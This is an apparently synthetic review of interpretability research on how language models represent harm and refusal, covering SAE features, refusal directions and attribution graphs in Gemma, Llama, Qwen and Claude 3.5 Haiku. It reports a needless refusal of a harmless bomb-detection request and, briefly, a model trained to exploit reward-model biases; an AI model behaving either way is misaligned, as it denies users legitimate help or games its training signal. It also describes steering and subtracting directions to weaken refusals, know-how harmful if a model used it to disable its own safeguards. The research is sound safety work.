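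In Gemma 2 2B, the features most similar to the refusal direction had little effect on refusal. Yeo and colleagues had ranked the features of all layers together, and they suspect that this favoured features from the layer where they took the direction. A feature that matters at another layer may point in a somewhat different direction and so rank lower. The same method worked well in Llama 3.1 8B, so similarity can still be useful.

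The result also depends on how researchers compute the direction. Kazei compared the difference between mean activations with the direction used by a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate refusals from wrong answers. The two directions were 63 degrees apart, and the difference in means contained more information about topics and dates. All 147 refusals in this dataset were replies to questions about events after a cutoff date, so recent dates and refusals tended to coincide.

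A direction that separates refusals well does not necessarily have a strong effect on them. Kazei fitted one probe to activations before the model's final normalisation and another to activations after it. The two were equally accurate, but steering along the first had only half the effect of steering along the second. Conversely, the feature with the strongest effect on the opening word had a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the probe direction that Kazei used for steering, which is well above the 0.02 or so expected by chance but far from a close match.

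### The first-token problem

Attribution comes closer to measuring a cause, but the usual metric for refusal covers only the choice between "I" and the first word of a compliant reply, even though a refusal may run to several sentences.

Suppose a model starts its reply to the bomb request with "I" 60 percent of the time and with "Making" 30 percent of the time, as in "Making a bomb is illegal". A feature that shifts 20 percentage points of probability from "Making" to "I" would get a large score, although the model would refuse just as often. A feature for first-person replies could also score well, because "I" can also begin a compliant reply such as "I can help with that".

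Yeo and colleagues found that attribution alone favoured features for creativity and programming syntax in Gemma. Changing the selected features affected refusal much less than they had hoped. The simpler search methods generally did better in Llama. Yeo and colleagues think this may be because Llama's dictionary is a TopK SAE, which has a fixed number of active features, while the number varies in Gemma's.

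Kazei's experiments suggest that getting a model to start its reply like a refusal may not be enough to make it refuse. When Qwen3-1.7B declines a question it can't answer, it nearly always begins with something like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". One feature's decoder vector promotes the word "As". For 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, Kazei pushed the activation at the last token of the prompt along that vector. The most likely first word became a refusal opening in all 30 cases, but only about a third of the complete replies were refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer.

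Kazei also forced the model to begin with the opening words without changing its activations, and again about a third of the replies became refusals. The feature therefore probably affects the complete reply only through the opening words it produces. The feature also fired on 49 percent of the wrong answers, so its activation alone can't mean that the model has decided to refuse.

The same dictionary contains features for hedging, politeness and official language that fire more on refusals than on wrong answers. Apart from the brief test of the apology feature, Kazei tested only the opening feature causally, so one of these other features could also contribute to the decision. The dictionary explained only about half of the variance in these activations and could have missed the relevant feature. Kazei did not test whether the refusals share a direction with refusals of harmful requests.

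### Combining direction and attribution

Yeo and colleagues shortlist features by similarity, then rank them by attribution. At each layer, they keep the features closest to the refusal direction. This excludes features that can affect the first word of the response but are unrelated to refusal, such as the one for programming syntax. Because each layer has its own shortlist, features far from the layer where the direction was found can still be selected.

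The researchers then use attribution patching to estimate how much each remaining feature contributes to the choice between "I" and a compliant opening. This method normally needs a second prompt of the same length, which is hard to find for most harmful requests, so they use the same prompt with the refusal direction removed from the activations. They average each feature's score over the prompt's tokens and select the features with the highest scores.

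In the final test, the researchers change the selected features throughout generation and check whether the model still refuses 100 requests from each of three collections of harmful prompts. They use a separate classifier to judge whether each complete reply does what the user asked. Searching for refusal phrases would have been misleading, because a reply of repeated nonsense contains no refusal but doesn't help the user. Llama Guard, a commonly used safety classifier, would also have been misleading, because it often labelled such replies unsafe.

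The combined method found features with a strong effect on refusal in both models. It also did less damage to Gemma than choosing the features whose activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 62.2 to 60.1 percent when the features chosen by the combined method were changed, and to 23.2 percent when those chosen by activation difference were changed. Llama lost more accuracy on a set of science questions under the combined method, from 81.7 to 77.6 percent.

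This search uses the refusal direction twice, first as a filter and then in place of a second prompt, so it is likely to miss features that contribute to refusal in ways the direction doesn't capture. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the direction and that a small set of features may leave out relevant ones. They also selected and tested the features on the same prompts, since their aim was to compare search methods. The method reduces the first-token problem but doesn't solve it, because the first word still determines the ranking within the shortlist.

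The researchers then repeated the search for seven categories of harm, which let them separate refusal features, shared by every category, from harm features. Changing the refusal features affected refusal more than changing the harm features did, even within a single category, which supports this division. They used the group of refusal features as the endpoint when they tested the influence of harm features.

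### Features that change the model's behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues call a feature a mediator if intervening on it reliably changes the behaviour. This definition is broader than the mediating role described above, because it doesn't require the feature to pass on the influence of anything earlier in the model. They chose the feature that most consistently raised refusals on a sample of 250 prompts, and held it at a high value in every reply.

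At the weaker of two settings, the average success rate of multi-turn jailbreak attempts fell from 55.9 to 42.7 percent, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.8 to 58.6 percent, although it didn't refuse any of the test's questions. At the stronger setting, accuracy fell to 36.0 percent, and the model chose answer C far more often than the others.

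These losses probably occurred because holding almost any feature at a high value on every token disrupts the model, rather than because refusal shares features with general ability. Amplifying the philosophy feature also reduced accuracy, in some cases by more. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features are barely active on harmless prompts, whereas this kind of intervention forces them on.

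A later study, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found much the same trade-off after training dictionaries on the chat versions of Qwen3. The study listed the features active during one refusal of a hacking request and kept the one that was most effective when amplified. The table shows results from both studies on WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The studies ran separate evaluations, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

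| Model | Study | Harmful prompts refused, before → after | Harmless prompts refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | O'Brien and colleagues | 58.3% → 90.7% | 6.0% → 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | O'Brien and colleagues | 59.8% → 80.0% | 3.1% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | He and colleagues | 26.3% → 40.1% | 4.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | He and colleagues | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% |

In all four models, amplifying the features made the model refuse more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. Joad and colleagues found the same pattern for all 11 of their refusal directions. If the features represent a judgment about harm, amplifying them overrides that judgment.

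The control experiment by He and colleagues is harder to interpret. Steering Qwen3-1.7B along a random feature reduced its refusal rate on harmful WildGuard prompts to 0.9 percent. This confirms that the choice of feature matters, but the random feature was clearly not a neutral comparison. He and colleagues counted any reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so their score doesn't distinguish helpful answers from nonsense among the other replies. Refusals also fell sharply when they steered too strongly along the chosen feature.

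### Control and ordinary use

Even a clean intervention may show only that a feature can cause refusals. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, test whether the model relies on a feature at the values it takes on ordinary prompts. They pair a prompt that tends to produce the behaviour with a similar prompt that doesn't, and swap the feature's values between them:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{B'_{-} - B_{-}}{B_{+} - B_{-}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{B_{+} - B'_{+}}{B_{+} - B_{-}}.$$

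Here $B_{+}$ is the average level of the behaviour on the prompts that tend to produce it, $B_{-}$ is the average level on the others, and a prime marks the level after the swap. Suppose a model refuses 70 percent of the first set of prompts and 10 percent of the second. If installing the feature's value raises the lower rate to 16 percent, $\rho_{\text{install}}$ is 6/60, or 0.1. If removing it lowers the higher rate to 25 percent, $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ is 45/60, or 0.75. The model would then rely on this feature to refuse, but the feature alone would not be enough to produce refusal.

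In a further test, called downstream rescue, researchers change something earlier in the model that affects both the feature and the behaviour, then restore the feature while leaving the earlier change in place. If the behaviour returns, that is good evidence that the feature mediates at least part of the earlier influence. A deciding feature should also score well on the installation and removal tests. Low scores don't rule out some other causal role, since several features may carry the same information.

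Che and Li applied their tests to a published Gemma feature that activates on names the model doesn't know. Strong steering along this feature makes the model say that it can't answer. However, setting the feature to its ordinary values reproduced only a small fraction of the natural difference between known and unknown names. The feature can therefore control the behaviour but accounts for little of it in normal use.

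Directions computed from the difference between known and unknown names had different effects in different models. In Llama 3.1 8B, installation had a strong effect, but removal and rescue had weak effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removal had a stronger effect, while installation and rescue had weak effects. A single steering experiment would not have revealed this difference.

These results concern questions about unfamiliar names, not harmful requests. As a check, Che and Li also tested a separately fitted refusal direction, and it affected refusals of instructions when kept at natural values. The weak result for the unknown-name feature is therefore unlikely to be due to insensitive tests. The refusal features that O'Brien and colleagues and He and colleagues found have passed only the steering test, so it is less certain that they contribute to ordinary refusals than that they can produce new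 ones.

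## Do features for harmful content cause the refusal features to fire?

Researchers have tested the link between harm features and refusal in two ways. They added harmful concepts to requests that a model would normally answer, to see whether it would then refuse. They also suppressed harm features in requests that a model would normally refuse, to see whether the refusal features weakened.

### Adding a harmful concept to an ordinary request

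A short exploratory study tried adding concepts in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Yeo and colleagues later took up a question it had left open. The researchers took the refusal direction from layer 15 at the last template token and used the projection onto it, $R$, as a measure of how close the model was to refusing. They then computed the gradient of $R$ at layer 5 and projected it onto the decoder vector of every feature there:

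$$s_i = \sum_t v_i \cdot \nabla_{x_t^{(5)}} R,$$

where $t$ runs over the prompt's tokens. This is the score for inactive features described earlier, added up over the prompt.

The researchers wrote three requests that Gemma answers but comes close to refusing. They asked for a strategy for hugging a person, help with a wet-lab experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to transfer money for a service. The highest-scoring features for the hugging request included ones for sexual content, sexual violence and domination. Those for the wet-lab request included death, infectious disease and apocalypse, and those for the payment request included scams, hiding and fakes. The lowest-scoring features for the hugging request represented harmless readings of it, such as social gestures and farewells.

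When the researchers added one of the top features to the prompt, usually at about its highest recorded activation, Gemma refused and gave reasons that matched the feature. For example, with the infectious disease feature added, it declined the wet-lab question, saying the work might create a dangerous pathogen. Steering along the refusal direction produced refusals with different content, and random features raised $R$ less. The researchers added the features only at the prompt's tokens, not the reply's, so the features must have acted through the model's representation of the request.

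The study is good evidence that a harmful concept early in the model can cause a refusal. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary refusals, because Gemma normally answers all three requests, so there was no refusal to explain. A request about hugging would also be unlikely to activate a feature for sexual violence at full strength. The researchers called the prompts very cherry-picked. They expected the method to find interpretable features only near the border, and even there the results depended on the exact wording.

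When the reason given for a refusal matches the added concept, this shows that the concept reached the reply, but not that it travelled through the refusal features. The model attends to the prompt while it writes its reply, so a feature for infectious disease could lead the model to mention pathogens no matter what caused the refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that the vocabulary and framing of a refusal can be steered while the decision stays the same. Its experiment added a direction for harmful content to prompts that Gemma 2 9B already refused, with random directions of the same size as a control.

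### Suppressing harm features in a refused request

Yeo and colleagues used CatQA, a collection of harmful questions sorted by type, and kept the seven of its 11 categories in which the model refused more than 80 percent of the questions: illegal activity, child abuse, hate and violence, physical harm, economic harm, fraud and adult content. For each category, they used the combined method of direction and attribution to select the features most responsible for refusal. Seven features in Gemma 2 2B and ten in Llama 3.1 8B were selected for every category. The researchers called these the refusal features, $F_R$, and the rest of each selection the harm features, $F_H$. The harm features often fire on words related to their meaning. For example, a feature for risky behaviour fires on "overdosing".

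The researchers then rescaled the harm features to suppress them and measured the refusal features on the template tokens, where these are most active. The suppression rate is

$$\Delta A = \frac{A(F_R) - A(F_R \mid \mathrm{do}(F_H))}{A(F_R)},$$

where $A$ is the activation of the refusal features and "do" marks the intervention. A rate of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the refusal features fall silent. As a control, they intervened on a random set of features 100 times as large. The results are averages over the seven categories.

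| Model | Suppression of refusal features: harm features | Suppression of refusal features: random features | Drop in probability of "I": harm features | Drop in probability of "I": random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The refusal features lost about half of their activation in both models. This is the most direct evidence for the link so far, because the refusal features themselves were measured. However, the probability that the reply began with "I" fell almost twice as far in Gemma as in the other model, so something other than the average activation of these few features must also influence the first word.

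In the same paper, Yeo and colleagues changed either the harm features or the refusal features while freezing the other group at its original values. In Llama, changing the harm features had little effect on refusal when the refusal features were frozen, as we would expect if the harm features act mainly through the refusal features. In Gemma, the harm features kept more of their effect, so part of their influence probably doesn't pass through the refusal features. Yeo and colleagues found that harm features are also active on the template tokens and suggest that they may affect refusal directly from there. These results are only roughly comparable with the table, because the freezing experiment judged complete replies and the table concerns the first word.

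### Are the shared features really refusal features?

A feature for danger in general would also appear in all seven categories. The categories had high refusal rates by design, so nearly every request in the experiment was both harmful and refused, and the data can't show whether a shared feature responds to harm or to refusal. With fewer categories, some features would move from the harm group to the refusal group, because a feature can more easily appear in all of five selections than in all of seven.

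The labels give mixed support. Several of the shared features have labels about caution, safety or approval, which would suit a refusal feature. One in Llama has a label about violence and the consequences of conflict, which sounds more like harm. Yeo and colleagues also found features for violence, legal terminology and consequences that are shared by several categories but not all. They speculate that the model may represent harm first, then legality, then consequences, and only then refusal. If so, dividing the features into two groups is too coarse.

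The stronger argument for calling the shared features "refusal features" is that intervening on them affected refusal more than intervening on the category-specific features did. But a feature that represents harm in general could have the same effect if it were close to the refusal decision. To tell the two apart, researchers need requests where harm and refusal don't match, such as harmless questions that the model refuses.

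### Are the harm features upstream?

Yeo and colleagues selected features at every layer and sorted them only by category, so their procedure doesn't place the harm features in earlier layers. In Gemma, the largest shares of the selected features came from a few neighbouring middle layers. Because influence runs only forward through the model, the suppression implies that at least some harm features come before some refusal features, but not that the two groups form successive stages.

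It also doesn't establish that a signal travelled from a word such as "bomb" to the template tokens, because the researchers intervened on every token, including the template tokens where they measured the result. At those tokens, lowering a harm feature subtracts its vector from the same residual stream that the refusal features read. Any refusal feature whose encoder vector overlaps with that vector loses some of its input, even if the blocks in between compute nothing.

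The harm and refusal features are likely to overlap somewhat because the selection favoured features close to the refusal direction in both groups. A harm feature and a refusal feature with average similarities to that direction, and nothing else in common, would have a similarity to each other of about 0.19 × 0.23 ≈ 0.04. This is small for one pair, but the effects of several harm features in neighbouring layers can add up. Researchers could measure this contribution by suppressing the harm features only on the words of the request, and then only on the template tokens.

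### Is the random control fair?

Rescaling, like ablation, does nothing to an inactive feature, so random features can be too weak a control. Suppose a category has 10 harm features, so the random set has 1,000, and one feature in 500 fires on a given token. Rescaling the random set then changes about two features on that token, and these may have nothing to do with the request. The harm features were chosen for the experiment because they are active on such requests and matter for the reply.

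Yeo and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to make the models refuse harmless requests. The refusal features were barely active on those requests, so rescaling them had little effect, and they set the activations to a fixed value instead. The random set is larger, which partly compensates for its inactive features, and in Llama the random features did suppress the refusal features by 0.19. Subtracting the random set's effect leaves a difference of 0.43 in Gemma and 0.32 in Llama.

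The control therefore rules out that rescaling a large random part of the dictionary would have as large an effect, but rescaling any features equally active on the request could still do so. The matched controls described earlier would test that. Using harm features from another category would test whether features for fraud matter less than features for weapons when the request is about a bomb. Yeo and colleagues tried swapping features between categories, but they measured the models' replies, not the refusal features.

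### How much of the effect is left?

After the intervention, the refusal features kept 52 percent of their activation in Gemma and 49 percent in Llama. Some of this remaining activation probably depends on harm features that the small selection missed, and some may depend on parts of the activations that the dictionary can't reconstruct. Some may also be unrelated to harm, because the chat template or the form of the request could raise the refusal features a little on any prompt.

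Even the half that disappeared may overstate how much ordinary refusals depend on the harm features, because the rescaling pushed those features below zero instead of only removing them. If the response is linear, pushing a feature as far below zero as it was above has twice the effect of removing it, so plain ablation would better measure how much the refusal features normally depend on harm features. The averages also hide variation between requests. A rate of about 0.5 could mean that every refusal depends partly on these harm features, or that half of the refusals depend on them completely.

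### Requests on which harm and refusal diverge

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies requests where harm and refusal don't occur together. Chat models sometimes answer harmful requests, and sometimes refuse harmless ones that contain alarming words. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" The researchers collected both kinds of mistake for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They did not use a feature dictionary.

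They compared activations at two places, the last token of the instruction and the last template token. At each place they computed the average activation for ordinary harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it accepted. They then checked which average the mistakes resembled. For an activation $h^{(l)}$ at the last instruction token in layer $l$, the harm score over $L$ layers is

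$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big],$$

where each $\mu$ is one of the averages. A similar score at the last template token compares refused with accepted requests.

The mistakes grouped by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last template token. In Llama 2, refused harmless requests had clearly negative harm scores, and many accepted harmful requests had positive ones. The researchers also tested nearby tokens, but only the last instruction token sorted both kinds of mistake by harm in all three models.

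If a model represents harm at one token and refusal at another, the first representation could cause the second. To test this, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and added it to harmless instructions. Llama 3 then refused up to 94 percent of them, compared with 100 percent for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction worked best two layers earlier than the refusal direction, which is consistent with harm features driving refusal features. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, however, it caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. The researchers suggest that the harm signal may sometimes not be enough to cause refusal.

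Both directions can cause refusals, so this experiment alone doesn't show that they represent different things. The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm. The models had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't, which reversed the usual connection between harm and a negative reply. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests made the models answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

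The two interventions covered different tokens, which complicates the comparison. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they applied it to the whole input, including the question and the template tokens. This could explain part of the difference in the answers. The refusal direction's weak effect on the tokens before the question also suggests that the model uses that direction mainly at later tokens.

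Zhao and colleagues also computed separate directions for each category in CatQA, the dataset Yeo and colleagues used. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Harmfulness therefore seems more category-specific than refusal, as the division into $F_H$ and $F_R$ assumes. This agreement is encouraging because the methods are very different, but it can't confirm the role of any particular feature.

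The category directions also differed in their effects. For requests about hate and violence, subtracting the direction for that category made Qwen2 classify every request as harmless. Subtracting the direction for adult content had the same effect, but subtracting the one for political campaigning worked for only 32 percent of these requests. The model's categories of harm evidently don't match the dataset's neatly.

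These results are compatible with a chain from harm to refusal, but they also show its limits. Harm can cause refusal, but the refused harmless questions have low harm scores, so those refusals must have another cause, perhaps a reaction to certain words. For the accepted harmful requests, the model represents harm but doesn't refuse. Further training can also change refusal while leaving the representation of harm mostly unchanged. When the researchers trained the models to accept harmful requests, the harm scores of new harmful requests hardly changed. They describe their paper as an existence proof and note that harm and refusal may be interleaved in ways they did not study. Their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

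### Do later studies confirm the separation?

Several studies have found low cosine similarity between the two directions. Zhao and colleagues measured about 0.1 in Llama 2. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reports 0.16 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports weak similarity and calls the two representations partially distinct.

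But the angle between the two directions depends heavily on how researchers compute them. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions from the instruction token of GPT-OSS-20B, with largely overlapping sets of prompts, their cosine similarity was 0.977, but within the model's written reasoning it was 0.49. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) made a similar claim of separation, which failed a test that varied harm and alarming wording independently. Refusals of harmless but alarming requests had made the measured similarity too low.

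The test with the appended question is better evidence than the angle, but its results have only partly held up. Adding the harm direction reversed 33 percent of judgments in Qwen2.5 14B and at first seemed to reverse 23 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the Llama test with a random direction of the same size as a control, the harm direction reversed no judgments and moved the answers towards "safe".

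Training can apparently also strengthen the connection. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. This improvement suggests that the connection is not already strong in ordinary chat models.

Reblitz-Richardson also estimated how much of the refusal signal comes from harm. The experiment used pairs of similar requests, such as a request for help embezzling an employer's funds and a request for help handling them honestly. It copied part of the activation from one request to the other, either along a single harm direction or along a larger set of directions for moral content in general. It then measured how far the projection onto the refusal direction moved, as a share of the movement from copying the whole activation.

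| Model | Share of the effect from one harm direction | Share from the moral directions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.85 |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, depends on harm and hardly at all on broader moral content. The moral directions accounted for 0.66 of the effect on the same model's judgments of right and wrong, so the moral information was available. But the harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect on refusal, and the rest comes from unidentified parts of the activation. In Llama, refusal seems to depend on moral content well beyond harm. The result for Qwen was inconclusive, with only 19 pairs.

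OLMo's figures come from 42 pairs, and the interval for the difference between refusal and moral judgment includes zero. The figures also measure movement along the refusal direction rather than refusals. OLMo refused only about 17 percent of the most plainly malicious requests in a graded series, so a large change along that direction may not change most of its replies.

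## What does a full refusal pathway look like in a production model?

Most experiments on harm and refusal features so far used small open models, and each tested only part of the path from a request to its refusal. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the whole path in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built attribution graphs from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, then tested the graphs by intervening on the original model.

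The main example is the request "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". Haiku will write an advertisement for either product alone but refuses to write one for the two together, because mixing them produces chloramine, a toxic gas. The model therefore has to infer the danger from the combination.

### From bleach and ammonia to "I apologize"

Anthropic trained Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", which makes "I" a better proxy for refusal here than in many other models. The researchers traced back from that word. Read forwards, the graph has five main steps:

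1. Features for single words fire on "cleaning", "bleach" and "ammonia". Other features register that a human has made a request and that the Assistant, the character the model plays in a chat, should reply.
2. The word features activate features for the dangers of mixing bleach, ammonia and related household products such as vinegar.
3. The danger features activate more general features for harmful requests.
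4. The harmful-request features activate features for situations in which the Assistant should refuse.
5. Those features activate others that promote "I" as the first word of a refusal.

The last three steps are less distinct than the list suggests, since the researchers found the boundaries between these groups fuzzy.

The graph also has a side branch of features for warning the user. The Assistant and refusal features suppress this branch, so the model declines instead of explaining the danger. Lindsey and colleagues suspect the suppression comes from strong training towards a standard apology, even where a warning would be appropriate.

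The more direct request "How do I make a bomb?" follows a similar path. Features for bombs and weapons combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb, which activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. These, together with features for the chat format, activate the features for harmful requests and refusal. The two paths start from different harms but lead to features of the same general kind.

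Lindsey and colleagues often found harmful-request features active on the line breaks between the user's request and the Assistant's turn. This is consistent with findings in smaller models, where information about harm reaches the template tokens before the reply begins.

### Removing parts of the path

The researchers suppressed three groups of features in turn and recorded the model's most likely reply to the bleach and ammonia request.

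| Features suppressed | Effect on other features | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing the products | The refusal and warning features weakened | The model complied, but added a warning later |
| Harmful requests | The features for the specific danger stayed active | A public safety announcement more than an advertisement |
| Human and Assistant context | The usual refusal weakened, which released the warning features | An immediate warning |

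The warning came late in the first case because the researchers suppressed the danger features only on the prompt. Those features could still activate on the reply, once the model had written "bleach" and "ammonia" itself.

The second result is the most informative. Without the harmful-request features, Haiku no longer refused outright, but its response still reflected the danger. Recognizing that something is dangerous and treating the request as one to refuse are therefore partly separate steps, as the experiments on harmfulness and refusal directions also suggested. The third result supports the side branch because, according to the graph, weakening the features that suppress the warning features should make the warning features more influential.

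These are three replies to one prompt. The researchers compared them only with the unmodified model's reply and did not include a control that suppressed random, equally active features. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce a coherent safety announcement, which partly makes up for the missing control. As in the experiments by Yeo and colleagues, the interventions pushed features below zero, so they probably overstate how much an ordinary refusal depends on each group. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's output, rather than in other features, as the most important validation.

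### Many harms, one kind of request

The researchers used the dictionary's weights to find connections that hold beyond a single prompt. They started from a general harmful-request feature and looked for its strongest connections, adjusted for how often the features fire together. Upstream, they found features for particular harms, including assassination, blackmail and criminals, which are not specific to conversations between a human and the Assistant. Downstream, they found refusal features in deeper layers.

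As a check, Lindsey and colleagues generated attribution graphs for 200 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, which covers many kinds of harm, and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the Assistant refused, and they were strongly connected to one another in the weights. Their decoder vectors formed several loose groups by meaning. The researchers conclude that refusal is more complicated than one linear classifier, which agrees with the concept cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found in open models.

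This map probably shows what promotes refusal better than what prevents it, because weights adjusted in this way tend to miss suppression.

### Did fine-tuning connect the harms?

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model acquires separate concepts for many kinds of harm during pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. In their account, fine-tuning, the later training that turns the model into an assistant, then connects these concepts to a new, more general concept of a harmful request, which triggers refusal.

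The researchers give three pieces of evidence. In the finished model, the features for particular harms have positive connections to the harmful-request features. The features for particular harms also fire mostly on text resembling pretraining data, while the harmful-request features fire mostly when a human asks the Assistant for something harmful. Finally, dictionaries they trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features.

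The connections were found in the model's weights, but the order in which the model acquired them is an interpretation. The most direct test would be to trace the same connections before and after fine-tuning, and evidence from the finished model can't replace that comparison.

The missing refusal features are also weaker evidence than they seem. The web-text dictionary that Kissane and colleagues tested also represented refusal poorly, even though the model had already been trained for chat. They got better results with a base-model dictionary, which suggests that some of the representation may exist before fine-tuning. If so, fine-tuning would strengthen or redirect it more than create it.

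Another experiment in the Haiku paper makes the proposed history more plausible. It used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which are systems that score replies during training. One feature represented these biases as described in documents from the model's training. It fired on all 100 short prompts in chat format but on only one of them without the format, and in the attribution graphs it received direct input from the features for the human and the Assistant. Lindsey and colleagues think that fine-tuning most likely created this link. If so, fine-tuning can connect an existing concept to the chat format. The account of refusal also requires many concepts to feed into one general feature.

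### A refusal with no clear cause

The same method can also fail to fully explain a refusal. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, reported preliminary results for a request to explain how to make a bomb, with the letters of "bomb" separated by spaces. Haiku refused, as it does when the word is spelled normally. In this graph, however, features for bombs led directly to the features for harmful requests. The researchers found no features specifically for making a bomb, and the word "make" had very little influence.

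If "make" hardly mattered, Haiku should still refuse when the word is replaced with "detect", even though that request is harmless. Haiku did refuse, saying that it doesn't give advice about creating explosives, which the user hadn't asked for. When "bomb" is spelled normally, Haiku answers the question about detecting one.

The graph correctly predicted the needless refusal but didn't explain it. One bomb feature promoted several harmful-request features, but it can't have caused the refusal on its own, because it fired even more strongly on the normally spelled question that Haiku answered. Apart from that feature, the path led back mostly to error nodes. Chen and Lindsey speculate that the unusual spelling resembles disguised requests that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature that represents disguised text.

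They also found that the labels on the harmful-request features may be misleading. One such feature's activation on "How do I make a bomb?" was 79 percent of its strongest activation in a set of example texts, and its activation on "What's in The Anarchist Cookbook?" was 78 percent. The feature evidently responds to more than requests for help causing harm. This could contribute to needless refusals, although the experiment didn't test that.

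Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe the published examples as successes and existence proofs, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Declining for lack of knowledge

Haiku also declines questions it can't answer. The researchers asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to the model, and it replied with an apology that it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Guessing is reasonable when the task is to continue a text, but fine-tuning has trained the Assistant not to guess.

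In the graph for the chat question, features for sport promote the name of a sport, but a stronger path through a group of "can't answer" features promotes "I". Features that fire on nearly any chat between a human and the Assistant activate this group directly, so it seems to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate it, and they too seem to activate by default whenever a name appears.

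When the Assistant is asked about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive. Features related to Jordan suppress them, both directly and through "known answer" features, which fire when the question is about something the Assistant probably knows. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find similar features for known and unknown entities.

The interventions mostly supported this account:

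| Question about | Change to the features | Most likely start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | "I", 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" strengthened | "Chess", 51%; "I" fell to 9% |
| Batkin | "Unfamiliar name" suppressed | "Chess", 88%; "I" fell to 1% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" suppressed | "Chess", 39% |
| Jordan | None | "Basketball", 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" strengthened | "I", 54%; "Basketball" fell to 34% |
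| Jordan | "Unfamiliar name" strengthened | "Basketball", 99% |

Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Jordan question sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", which suggest uncertainty.

Unexpectedly, strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, even at strengths that disrupted the model. The features that respond to Jordan may suppress "can't answer" so strongly that strengthening the name features makes no difference. The researchers also had to use changes that were large compared with the features' ordinary activations, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Another reason for caution is that the similar feature Che and Li tested in Gemma accounted for little of that model's ordinary behaviour.

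The circuit may also explain some false answers. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known paper that he didn't write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the features that would have led it to decline. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. Haiku normally says it can't name any work by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, but when they strengthened the "known answer" features, it invented a book called "The Batson Principle".

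### Two ways to reach the same apology

The two circuits can produce the same opening words, but they respond to evidence in opposite ways. A much simplified version is

$$r_{\text{harm}} = \max(0,\; h - \theta), \qquad r_{\text{unknown}} = \max(0,\; d + u - k).$$

Here $h$ is the input from harm features and $\theta$ is the amount needed to start a refusal. In the other circuit, $d$ is the constant input from the chat format, $u$ is the input from an unfamiliar name and $k$ is the suppression from known answers. Suppose $d = 2$. For Batkin, with $u = 1$ and $k = 0$, the "can't answer" signal is 3. For Jordan, with $u = 0$ and $k = 4$, it is zero, and it stays at zero if $u$ rises to 1. These invented numbers illustrate how strengthening the "unfamiliar name" features could fail to produce a refusal.

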